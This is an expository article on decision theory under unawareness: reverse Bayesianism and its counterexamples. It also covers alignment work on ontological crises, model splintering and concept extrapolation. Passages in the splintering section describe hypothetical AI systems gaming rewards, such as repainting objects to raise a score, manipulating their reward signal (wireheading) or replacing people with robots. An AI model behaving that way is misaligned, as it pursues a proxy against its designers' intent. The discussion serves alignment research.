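# Alignment research that draws on decision theory under unawareness

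## What unawareness is and how beliefs should change when it shrinks

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. In the standard version, the agent has a complete list of the ways the world might be. It assigns a probability to each of them and a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) to each outcome. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Decision theory under unawareness drops the assumption that the list is complete. It studies how agents should reason when some possibilities have never occurred to them, both before and after they discover what they missed.

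Computer scientists and economists began to model unawareness in the late 1980s, and most philosophers took it up much later. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have run into a similar problem. Designers specify a goal using one set of concepts, and the system or the designers themselves later come to use different ones. The two literatures overlap in only a few places. The work in that overlap depends on a few ideas from unawareness theory and on one rule about belief that is still disputed.

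### Unawareness and uncertainty

Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use the example of a tenant who is choosing between renting and buying and has heard that the rent may go up. This is ordinary uncertainty. The tenant can assign a probability of, say, 0.4 to a higher rent and 0.6 to a rent that stays the same or falls, and weigh the two options accordingly. But the landlord might also sell the flat, leaving the tenant with nowhere to live, and the tenant has not thought of this. The tenant has no opinion about a sale, not even that it is improbable, and the two probabilities already add up to one.

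In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Burkhard Schipper (2022) describes unawareness as a lack of conception, whereas uncertainty is a lack of information. A person can still suspect that there are things she cannot conceive of, which economists call "awareness of unawareness".

Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. A person is unaware of a possibility if she could not take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because they lacked the science. Someone who forgets to think about her health when choosing a career is also unaware, although she has the concept of health and would recognise its importance at once if reminded. Steele and Stefánsson treat the cases alike because in both the possibility plays no part in the decision.

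Conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating beliefs, cannot repair an omission of this kind. When an agent learns that A is true, the new probability of any B is the old probability of A and B together, divided by the old probability of A. If the tenant learns that the rent will not rise, the probability of no rise goes from 0.6 to 1 and the probability of a rise goes from 0.4 to 0. Conditionalisation can only remove possibilities from the list and share out their probability among those that remain, so it cannot add a possibility that was missing.

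### Refinement, expansion and the catch-all

When the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, the list gains a possibility that excludes both of the old ones, which is called expansion. Refinement instead splits an existing possibility into more specific ones. If the tenant then hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which affects the cost of a mortgage, "buy, with rents higher" splits into a version with higher interest and a version without.

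Steele and Stefánsson make the distinction exact by building possibilities out of basic propositions, which are simple statements such as "the rent rises" that contain no "and", "or" or "not". A possibility marks every basic proposition true or false in a way the agent regards as consistent, and its length is the number of propositions it marks true. Awareness grows when the agent acquires new basic propositions. A pure expansion adds possibilities without making any longer. A refinement adds possibilities and makes at least some longer, because each of those now includes a further detail. One episode can combine the two, as when the tenant thinks of the sale and the interest rate at the same moment.

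An agent can treat every discovery as a refinement by adding a placeholder, "something I have not thought of", to its list of possibilities and giving it a probability. Philosophers of science call this placeholder the catch-all, a term that goes back to Abner Shimony's 1970 work. If a tenant with a catch-all then thinks of a sale, she splits the catch-all into "the landlord sells" and "something else". Some economists' models also give the catch-all a utility, and it also appears in arguments about the long-run future.

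Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model of unawareness. They argue that "everything else" has a definite meaning only relative to the set of all possibilities, which an agent with limited awareness cannot access. They also argue that many agents do not suspect they are missing anything, so a model that gives every agent a catch-all misdescribes them. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest placeholder for the possibilities that an agent thinks she may have overlooked in a particular decision, but they use it only for agents who expect their awareness to grow.

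### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc described a comparable alignment problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety organisation. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment: the states that the model distinguishes and the things it contains. A programmer who specifies a goal by hand assigns utilities to the states of a model that the programmer understands. A capable agent will replace that model with a better one. The utility function is not defined over the new model's states, so the agent cannot plan until it resolves this.

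De Blanc gives the example of an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The goal was a function of the movement of atoms, and the new model has no such quantity. The designers could instead define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent. A reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

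The paper proposes translating the old utility function from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution. De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. De Blanc combines these requirements into a single quantity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. A search program then looks for the maps that minimize that quantity.

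De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent's goal carried over intact. It matched the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The discovery was therefore not a simple refinement, in which every new state falls wholly under one old state. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. The example is also an easy one, because the agent's sensors identify the right-hand end in both models. The paper does not work out a translation from atoms to quantum states.

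In both literatures, an agent moves to a richer or different set of possibilities and has to carry its beliefs or values over to it. Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's goals as given and ask how its beliefs should change. Their tenant still wants to make ends meet, and the only open question is how likely each outcome now is. De Blanc's agent already trusts its new model, so it may have no trouble with probabilities, but it doesn't know how good the new states are. To use unawareness theory, alignment researchers therefore have to extend its results about beliefs to values.

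### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for beliefs comes from two economists, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* printed in revised form as *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). Write P for the agent's probabilities before the discovery and P₊ for those after it. For any two old events A and B that exclude each other and had positive probability,

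P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B).

The discovery may lower the probabilities of old possibilities, but it does not change their ratios. The tenant in the earlier example gave probability 0.4 to a higher rent and 0.6 to the same or a lower one. The tenant now thinks of a sale and gives it 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the two old possibilities together. To keep their ratio at two to three, the tenant multiplies each old probability by 0.8 to get 0.32 and 0.48. In general, if the new possibility gets probability δ, every old probability is multiplied by 1 − δ.

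The name comes from running the calculation backwards. An ordinary Bayesian starts with a long list and conditionalises to get a shorter one, while this agent moves from the short list to the long one. Conditionalising the new probabilities on "no sale" would give back the old ones (0.32 divided by 0.8 is 0.4).

The rule is stricter for refinements. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) illustrates the version Richard Bradley defends with an example about tomorrow's weather. Someone who assigns probability 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather, and notices that the air might be humid or dry, should still assign 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather and divide that 0.2 between the humid and dry kinds. Bradley's reason is that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's beliefs about them. Conditionalisation is attractive for the same conservative reason,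 that beliefs should change only as far as new experience justifies.

The restriction to events that exclude each other is necessary. Suppose the tenant also wonders whether the new neighbours will be noisy or quiet. Thinking of a sale can take probability from "the rent rises" without taking any from "the neighbours are noisy", and the ratio of those two then changes. The ratio of noisy to quiet, which do exclude each other, can stay the same.

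Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice, and Surajeet Chakravarty, David Kelsey and Joshua Teitelbaum (2021) explain the derivation plainly in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. The model starts with a set of acts and a set of consequences, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence that either act might have, there are nine. The central axioms require that the agent's preferences between options, considered only over the states it already knew about, stay the same after the discovery. In expected utility theory, an agent's preferences among bets reveal how likely it thinks one event is compared with another, so if its preferences among bets on old events stay fixed, the relative probabilities of those events do too. Another axiom in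 Karni and Vierø's 2010 paper, invariant risk preferences, requires that the agent's ranking of lotteries not depend on which acts it is aware of.

The derivation does not determine the probability of the new possibility. The 0.2 in the tenant's case was arbitrary, and 0.02 or 0.7 would have satisfied the rule equally well. Karni and Vierø write in their conclusion that the theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". Chakravarty and colleagues partly address this by assuming that the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent, but the agent still needs the probability of the newly discovered result from some other source before the rest of the distribution follows.

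Schipper studies repeated sampling, as when a biologist collects specimens and some belong to unknown species. In this setting, the probability of finding something new can be estimated. A rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan puts the chance that the next draw will be something new at 1/(T + 1) after T draws, so one in ten after nine. Schipper proves that this rule and two more general ones satisfy reverse Bayesianism. All three rules depend on a long run of similar trials and a symmetry among them, and a tenant who thinks of a sale for the first time has no such run.

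### When the discovery bears on the old possibilities

The conservative argument for reverse Bayesianism assumes that a discovery does not affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson give examples where it plainly does. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. Suppose he had thought an affair twice as likely as a warm friendship. Under reverse Bayesianism he must go on thinking so, however seriously he takes the idea of a party. But a party would explain what he saw without an affair, so he can reasonably become less suspicious. Steele and Stefánsson give a similar example from the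 history of science. When Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists gained a new theory and also changed their relative confidence in older hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

These are expansions, but refinements can have the same effect. A filmgoer knows that the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. The owner has simple tastes, so the language is probably simple, and the filmgoer associates simple language with thrillers. Just drawing this distinction leads the filmgoer to consider a thriller more likely than before.

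Defenders of the rule can say that two things happen in such cases. The agent's awareness grows, which leaves the ratios alone, and then the agent separately learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the man learns nothing further between hearing of the party and changing his mind. They propose a restricted rule, on which the ratio of A's probability to B's should stay the same if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between them. This condition holds when the new propositions exclude both A and B, or when supposing one of the new propositions true leaves the ratio as it was. The agent checks the condition with its new probabilities, so it cannot use the condition to work out what those probabilities should be. Steele and Stefánsson present the restricted rule as a way to recognise when conservatism is appropriate, and have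 doubts about whether it is a substantive norm at all.

Mahtani's counterexample to reverse Bayesianism does not depend on evidence in this way. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The guest gives probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, "the singer is a tenant" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant. "Landlord" and "tenant" exclude each other, so reverse Bayesianism keeps their probabilities equal, and since one of them must be true, each stays at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too. That is all the probability that a tenant is singing, so the guest must give zero to the second tenant despite now being aware of that possibility.

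The trouble arises because the discovery is a refinement of "tenant" and an expansion relative to "Bob", and the guest had no reason to distinguish those two propositions beforehand. The restricted rule does better here. It keeps "landlord" and "Bob" equally probable but lets their probabilities change relative to "tenant", so the guest can give a third to each of the three people. Mahtani then presents a case with the same logical form in which the restricted rule gives the wrong answer. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and a spectator who believes that the tails side always shows a lion gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. The spectator then learns that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, with the lion and Stonehenge sharing the rest. But the restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally probable, so giving Stonehenge any probability lowers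 heads below 0.5. Since the two cases have the same structure but different right answers, no rule based only on that structure can get both right. Mahtani concludes that a theory must also take account of an agent's dispositions towards propositions it has not yet considered.

Two later proposals keep part of the rule by splitting the revision into stages. Joe Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases call for an account of how the agent's set of propositions changes, and that we need this account before we can say how probabilities should extend to the new set. De Blanc's procedure likewise first maps between the models and then transfers the numbers.

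Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) deals with discoveries that arrive together with information. A patient gives probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. The doctor reports that C has two variants and that the tests rule out the second. Under Piermont's rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, the patient first spreads the old probabilities over the finer list, for instance by giving each variant 1/8, and then conditionalises, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, because the news contradicted no part of either, while the ratio of A to C has risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Piermont acknowledges that if what the agent learns cuts across all the old categories, so that no old possibility lies wholly inside it, the rule allows almost any new beliefs as long as whatever had probability zero stays at zero. He likens this to a paradigm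 shift. De Blanc's physics example looks like a discovery of this kind.

### Arguments that stop agreeing

Philosophers have several arguments that a rational agent must update on evidence by conditionalisation. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Richard Pettigrew applies six of them to awareness growth to see what a rational agent must do when its awareness grows. The six arguments all lead to the same rule for ordinary evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth.

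Some of the arguments rest on the expected value of a plan for updating beliefs, measured in money or accuracy and calculated from the agent's present beliefs. To calculate it, the agent needs to know what it would come to believe in each possible state of the world. This works for evidence, because each state determines which evidence the agent would receive. But the states on the agent's present list don't determine which new ideas it will have, so the expected value can't be calculated and the argument yields no constraint. Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Anything Goes.

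Other arguments show that an agent who plans badly is open to a set of bets that together lose money in every case, or to a corresponding loss of accuracy. These arguments do carry over, and they support the Weak Reflection Principle, which says that the agent's present probabilities must be a weighted average of those it might move to. Pettigrew shows that this principle excludes little. In his example, someone thinks her friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She plans to lower her probability for "left" to 5/12 if she comes to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she comes to distinguish two kinds of conservative. She has no reason for either change, but the plan satisfies the principle because the two probabilities average to 1/2.

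The remaining arguments use the old probabilities to judge directly which new ones are best. For refinements, this means keeping every old probability exactly as it was, which Pettigrew calls Conservatism. For expansions, the old probabilities cover only part of the new list, so they cannot rank the possible new probabilities, and the result is again Anything Goes.

Pettigrew thinks that Conservatism is too strong, and gives a counterexample. A person sorts people's politics into liberal, centrist and conservative and, knowing nothing about Jan, gives each 1/3. Then she learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She still doesn't know how common any of these views are, so she might reasonably give each of the four 1/4. She now considers Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. The example relies on spreading probability evenly over whatever categories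 a person knows of, and someone who distrusts that practice will see the result as further evidence against it. But Pettigrew's argument requires only that her response be permissible.

All the arguments assume that an agent should rely on its earlier beliefs when deciding what to believe next. Discovering a new possibility often undermines that assumption, because the agent sees that it would have set its probabilities differently had it known of the possibility from the start. New evidence does this less often, since the agent has usually considered in advance that it might receive such evidence. Nobody can consider a particular new idea in advance without already having it. Normally only related beliefs are affected, so a person who discovers a fourth political category has no reason to revise her estimate of the number of white rhinos. For the beliefs that are affected, Pettigrew holds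 that there is no norm for when an agent should still rely on them, only a description of when agents tend to.

### Two ways to keep the Bayesian framework

Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) replies that orthodox Bayesianism needs no repair because it can already represent awareness growth. The orthodox set of possibilities includes everything that is possible and never changes. Suppose an agent about to unwrap a book has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. Because she has a view on whether the book is a novel or poetry, she also has a view on whether it is neither, and so has an attitude to the remaining possibilities. When she hears of short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". On this account, all awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions.

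De Canson uses cases to argue that we can sometimes judge how probable the catch-all is without knowing what is in it, contrary to the usual objection to this picture. If the giver is known to love experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a book of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later failed may be confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated. And even when we know what a hypothesis contains, it can be very hard to assign it a probability if the evidence is thin.

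This effectively answers the charge that the catch-all is uniquely intractable. It is less effective against Steele and Stefánsson's worry about agents who do not suspect that anything is missing. If such an agent in effect gives the catch-all probability zero, every possibility the agent later splits off from it will also have probability zero, and the problem with Mahtani's second tenant returns in a different way. De Canson also limits the claim to how a Bayesian should represent awareness growth, and sets aside which norms govern the probabilities afterwards. The counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism still hold whichever representation one prefers.

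In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a middle course, open-minded Bayesianism, for scientists who add new statistical hypotheses during an inquiry. Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide (2021) describe its two main versions in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*. In the "vocal" version, the scientist keeps a catch-all hypothesis, whose unspecified probability is represented by a symbol, and takes each new hypothesis out of it. The "silent" version has no such symbol. All probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses formulated so far, and when a new one is added with probability p, the scientist multiplies the others by 1 − p. For example, if two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and a third is added at 0.2, the first two fall to 0.32 and 0.48, exactly as in reverse Bayesianism.

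A standard Bayesian whose list of hypotheses contains the true one will, with probability one, converge on it as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that open-minded Bayesians, in all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions, lose this guarantee, even after the true hypothesis has been added to the list. The guarantee can fail because false hypotheses, each fitted to the data already in hand, may be added endlessly. Each one matches the past data perfectly and takes probability from the true hypothesis until later data expose it, and by then another has been added. Sterkenburg and de Heide propose two restrictions. The scientist gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data, treating it as having predicted those data exactly as well as the scientist's own earlier forecasts did. The scientist also limits how much prior probability new hypotheses can take from the catch-all.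 Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a version of the guarantee holds under both restrictions.

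## Model splintering: how a reward loses its meaning when the model changes

De Blanc's method translates one utility function between two given models. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a more general description of what happens to a goal when the model behind it changes. Armstrong called this problem model splintering. It occurs when an agent or its designers move to a new model, and the features on which they built a goal break down or stop having one clear meaning. Armstrong later co-founded Aligned AI, a company that tried to turn the idea into working algorithms.

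The podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives examples from the history of science. Inertial mass made sense in a Newtonian universe, but physicists had to rebuild the concept for relativity, where it had one clear successor. The everyday idea of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", has two successors, the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and the neuroscientist's account of how heat feels. An agent told long ago to keep people at a pleasant temperature would have to choose between them or find some way to respect both.

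### Models, refinements and refactorings

In Armstrong's formalism, a model has three parts, M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. A feature can have several values at once, like the frequency of white light, or none, like the height of white light. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes extreme speeds and very strong gravity. Q is a probability distribution that connects the features, so the agent can use some of them to infer something about the others. If Q contains the ideal gas law, for instance, the agent can work out a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount.

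A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, refines the first if it covers everything the first one covered and predicts at least as well. Armstrong makes this exact with a map q, which takes the environments in some part of E*, written E*₀, back to environments in E. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that q sends to it, and it may have many. The map makes it possible to put the old model's questions to the new one. For any two sets of old environments E₁ and E₂,

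Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)),

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q sends into E₁. M* refines M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q. Armstrong leaves the standard of "good" open, as some mixture of accuracy and simplicity.

The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law in this sense. It adds a feature, the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops that feature. Two rooms full of different gases at the same pressure, volume and temperature are one environment in the old model and two in the new one. Armstrong's sense of refinement is wider than the one in unawareness theory, because E* may also contain environments outside E*₀ that correspond to nothing in the old model. Here, "model refinement" means Armstrong's version.

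Now suppose that R is a reward function on the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new ones that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

Outside E*₀ there is no old environment to compare with, so the equation doesn't constrain R* there. Two refactorings can therefore agree on everything the designers had in mind and still differ on everything else.

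### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. A human supervisor who pays attention only to colour trains an AI system to count rubes, so the intended reward is the number of red objects. The system has better sensors and registers colour, shape, texture and glow. Since these four features always go together in training, the system could learn any of several rewards, including this odd one, where each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not:

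cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red.

A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0, the same as if the system were counting red objects. Any weights on these four features pass the test as long as they add up to one. The rewards give different scores only for objects that mix the features.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, dark cube) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
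| Blegg (blue, furred, glowing egg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The learned reward for the furred red cube is half what the supervisor would give it. The last row is worse, because a system that could repaint objects would double its reward by painting rubes blue, although the supervisor wanted red ones.

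The minus sign on "red" does no harm while every object is an ordinary rube or blegg. If the system can see only that an object is red, it uses Q to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and the total still comes to 1. New features can also be harmless. Suppose the system learns to tell red from reddish purple, and blue from bluish purple. If every rube is red or reddish purple and every blegg is blue or bluish purple, all the refactorings still agree about every object that might turn up.

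This suggests a first definition: a model refinement splinters a reward if the reward has several refactorings that disagree about environments that have nonzero probability.

### Why a refactoring has to be "natural"

The first definition is far too easy to satisfy. In a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, adding a single furred red cube splinters the reward, however unlikely that object is, because "count red" and "count smooth" disagree about it. Under this definition, even adding an ordinary rube would splinter the reward, because "count red objects, except this one" agrees with the original reward everywhere the old model applied and disagrees about the new rube. Letting the old scene run for a few more seconds would also splinter the reward.

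Philosophers know this construction from the problem of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and has been examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone does not determine which description to extend to emeralds examined after that date.

Armstrong therefore counts only "natural" refactorings. A natural refactoring must agree approximately with the old reward where the old model applied, and it must have a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward. The new features must also be simple to define. A model refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no natural refactoring, or if it has two or more that differ substantially. Armstrong admits that this definition depends mostly on what "simple" and "approximately" mean, and suggests measuring degrees of splintering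 instead of looking for a sharp line. But there is no agreed measure of simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the features the agent starts with. For example, different rewards will be simple for an agent whose basic feature is "temperature" than for one whose basic feature is "distance from normal temperature".

Another problem with the definition is that two natural steps do not always combine into one natural step. Suppose the designers first extend the colour-only model from the training objects to the whole world. "Count red" carries over, since colour is the only feature. When they then add shape to the model, "count red" carries over again. But if they move straight from the training objects to a world model with both colour and shape, the training data fit "count red" and "count cubes" equally well, and the reward splinters. Armstrong advises testing each new model directly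 against the training data, because an earlier extension may already have introduced an assumption that the data did not justify.

In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on strange extrapolations. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new maximum length nearly every day. A person's past behaviour fits the goal "keep my bank balance high" and the goal "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low" equally well. Armstrong agreed that models splinter constantly in this sense, but said the agent should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points towards one, much as scientists ignore grue.

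Filan asked how a programmer would put that into code. Armstrong suggested scoring the candidates by how simple they are, whether they avoid unexplained reversals, and how well they fit what people say they want their values to be like. He added that many of the odd candidates would cancel out, since for each one that suddenly reverses a value there is another that suddenly doubles it. Filan objected that the average of valuing human happiness and valuing its opposite is zero, which would leave the agent indifferent. Armstrong then compared the problem to induction, where everyone needs some prior belief about which patterns are likely to continue. The comparison is reasonable, but it means the agent needs a prior over ways of extending values before it can tell whether its values have splintered, and the formalism does not provide one.

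### Studying the transition instead of the ideal

Much of the theory of ideal agents starts from a complete list of possibilities and treats real agents as approximations. AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. Armstrong thinks this hides the important moment, when a goal stops making sense. If quantum physics replaces classical physics as the best explanation of its observations, AIXI shifts probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. It updates this way on any observation, so its calculations don't mark this shift as the one that made a goal about the motion of atoms meaningless.

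There may also be no ideal to approximate. Nobody has written down a complete moral system that a programmer could implement, and people manage without one. They begin with partial rules and extend them when new cases come up. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers meant but which most people now regard as a fair extension. A robot that sorts rubes from bleggs likewise has to deal with the odd objects that reach its conveyor belt, and doesn't need a theory of bleggs in every possible universe.

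A designer's ideal list of all possible worlds can be too narrow as well as too ambitious. It might leave out worlds with time travel, or with physical processes that no ordinary computer could imitate. The hard part is deciding what to do about the missing feature, and the agent has to do this without a larger set of possibilities that includes it. Armstrong grants that once the feature is known, a theorist can redescribe the episode as Bayesian updating on that larger set.

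Without the ideal, there is no longer a fixed standard for judging whether an extension was good. Armstrong accepts in the interview that whether a concept has extended "well" is a judgment based on our values, which also have to be extended. In de Blanc's corridor, a program could at least measure how closely two models' predictions matched, but accurate predictions don't determine whether furred red cubes are worth having.

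### What a system could do when its reward splinters

The most immediate use of the formalism is to detect when a system's situation differs from its training. Suppose the rube counter learns what the objects contain. In training, every rube held palladium, but in the wider world many rubes hold vanadium. "Contains palladium" was as good a description of the rewarded objects as "red", but the two descriptions now pick out different objects. By looking for splintering, the system could discover this change even though neither it nor the supervisor had noticed the feature during training.

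The same comparison could help with wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Armstrong imagines a system with two versions of each feature, one for the object and one for a detector's report about it. In training the two always match, so the system might learn to maximise reports. Once its model includes situations where a report is false, the reward splits into one version about objects and another about reports. The system could then ask which one its designers meant.

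The obvious response to splintering is for the system to ask a human. Existing methods already let a system choose which questions to ask, but they usually treat the reward as unknown and the human as a source of information about it. Armstrong treats the reward as known and what its features mean outside training as uncertain. This makes it easier to tell apart two situations that look alike. Sometimes people have a clear preference that the training data didn't capture, and asking will reveal it. In other cases the concept has splintered for people too, so they have no answer to give, however many questions the system asks.

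The system could also become cautious. AI safety researchers have proposed several cautious agents, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one. These designs have a setting for how cautious to be, but Armstrong argues that they come with no good guidance on how to choose it. The degree of splintering could guide that choice. If the natural refactorings disagree a little, the agent hedges between them. If they disagree a lot, it becomes very careful, for instance by judging each action under the least favourable refactoring. In the extreme case, the agent would try to keep the world within the range of environments where its reward still has one meaning.

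Hedging works best when the candidates can be satisfied together. Armstrong points out that most people could not say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, yet few of their possible answers lead to a world without art or a world without people. Hedging works badly when one candidate is the reverse of another. Armstrong told Filan, for example, that a utility function that assigns high value to extreme suffering is very hard to combine with one that assigns high value to flourishing.

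All of these responses miss a problem if no candidate reflects it. A system that learned from examples of happy and unhappy people might replace them all with cheerful robots, because everyone in the training data was human, so being human made no difference to the reward. Armstrong suggests penalising environments whose features are unlike those of the training data. Applied strictly, that would penalise the passage of time, since every moment after training has a new date. The designers would have to specify which features may change freely, and to do that well they would need to anticipate much of what the formalism was supposed to reveal.

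### Leaving the training data without changing the model

In machine learning, a system is "out of distribution" when its inputs are unlike the data it trained on. Armstrong presented model splintering as a way to restate that problem. A commenter on the proposal thought the connection was weak and gave a counterexample. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour, and is then shown a white cat. It is now out of distribution and will probably get the answer wrong, but its model has the same features and probabilities as before. The commenter argued that a system goes out of distribution because its inputs change, whereas splintering is a change that a learning system makes to its own model. The commenter also said that in most machine learning systems, from AIXI to ordinary neural networks, the set of features never changes and all the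 learning takes place in the probabilities, Q.

Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons about one situation may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it mattered for prevention, because engineers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the environment or detecting when it drifts, and against harmful changes of model by altering the learning system. The commenter agreed that the remedies are much the same once the damage is done, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong replied that he was mainly interested in what the agent could do for itself at that point, ideally while staying switched on. In the later interview, Armstrong put the two cases on a continuum, with a car in a new colour at one end and a change in fundamental physics at the other.

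Armstrong's formal definitions cover the white cat. They allow a model refinement in which the features and probabilities stay the same and only the set of environments grows. Armstrong's own example is the move from a training environment to a broader test environment. The reward "cat" then has two refactorings, one by colour and one by anatomy. But only an observer's model of the situation grows. The classifier does not refine its own model, so it has no reason to compare refactorings and raises no alarm. The commenter's distinction therefore matters directly for the proposed uses, because they all need a system that represents the new possibilities as new.

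The commenter also preferred to prevent splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which keep their meaning however the model changes. De Blanc had already considered this kind of solution and found it unsatisfactory.

### From splintering to concept extrapolation

Armstrong later restated the formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. This version can describe any change of ontology, including very strange ones, but slides from Armstrong's talk at the Topos Institute list several limits, including that the features and the improvements to Q fit poorly into the new framework and that changes of model are "not so easy to understand" in it. In the interview, Armstrong doubted that the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. It is so general that one can easily build toy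 cases in which a goal extends smoothly and others in which it cannot extend safely. Which kind resembles human values was, in Armstrong's view, more a question for experiments than for theory.

By then Armstrong had shifted focus from the problem to the response, which Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. The fullest short account is *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote. It defines concept extrapolation as extending a concept into a new context while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a reward, the primer calls the problem value splintering and the response value extrapolation.

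Franklin and colleagues use death as their main example. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and occurred together with the other features that mattered, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for multiple killings. Doctors changed the definition to brain death, and a future technique for repairing brains would force another change. Franklin and colleagues conclude that human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, and that a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. They recommend continuing to train models after deployment and regularly testing them on data that differ from the training data. The primer doesn't formally define a good extrapolation or report any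 experiments.

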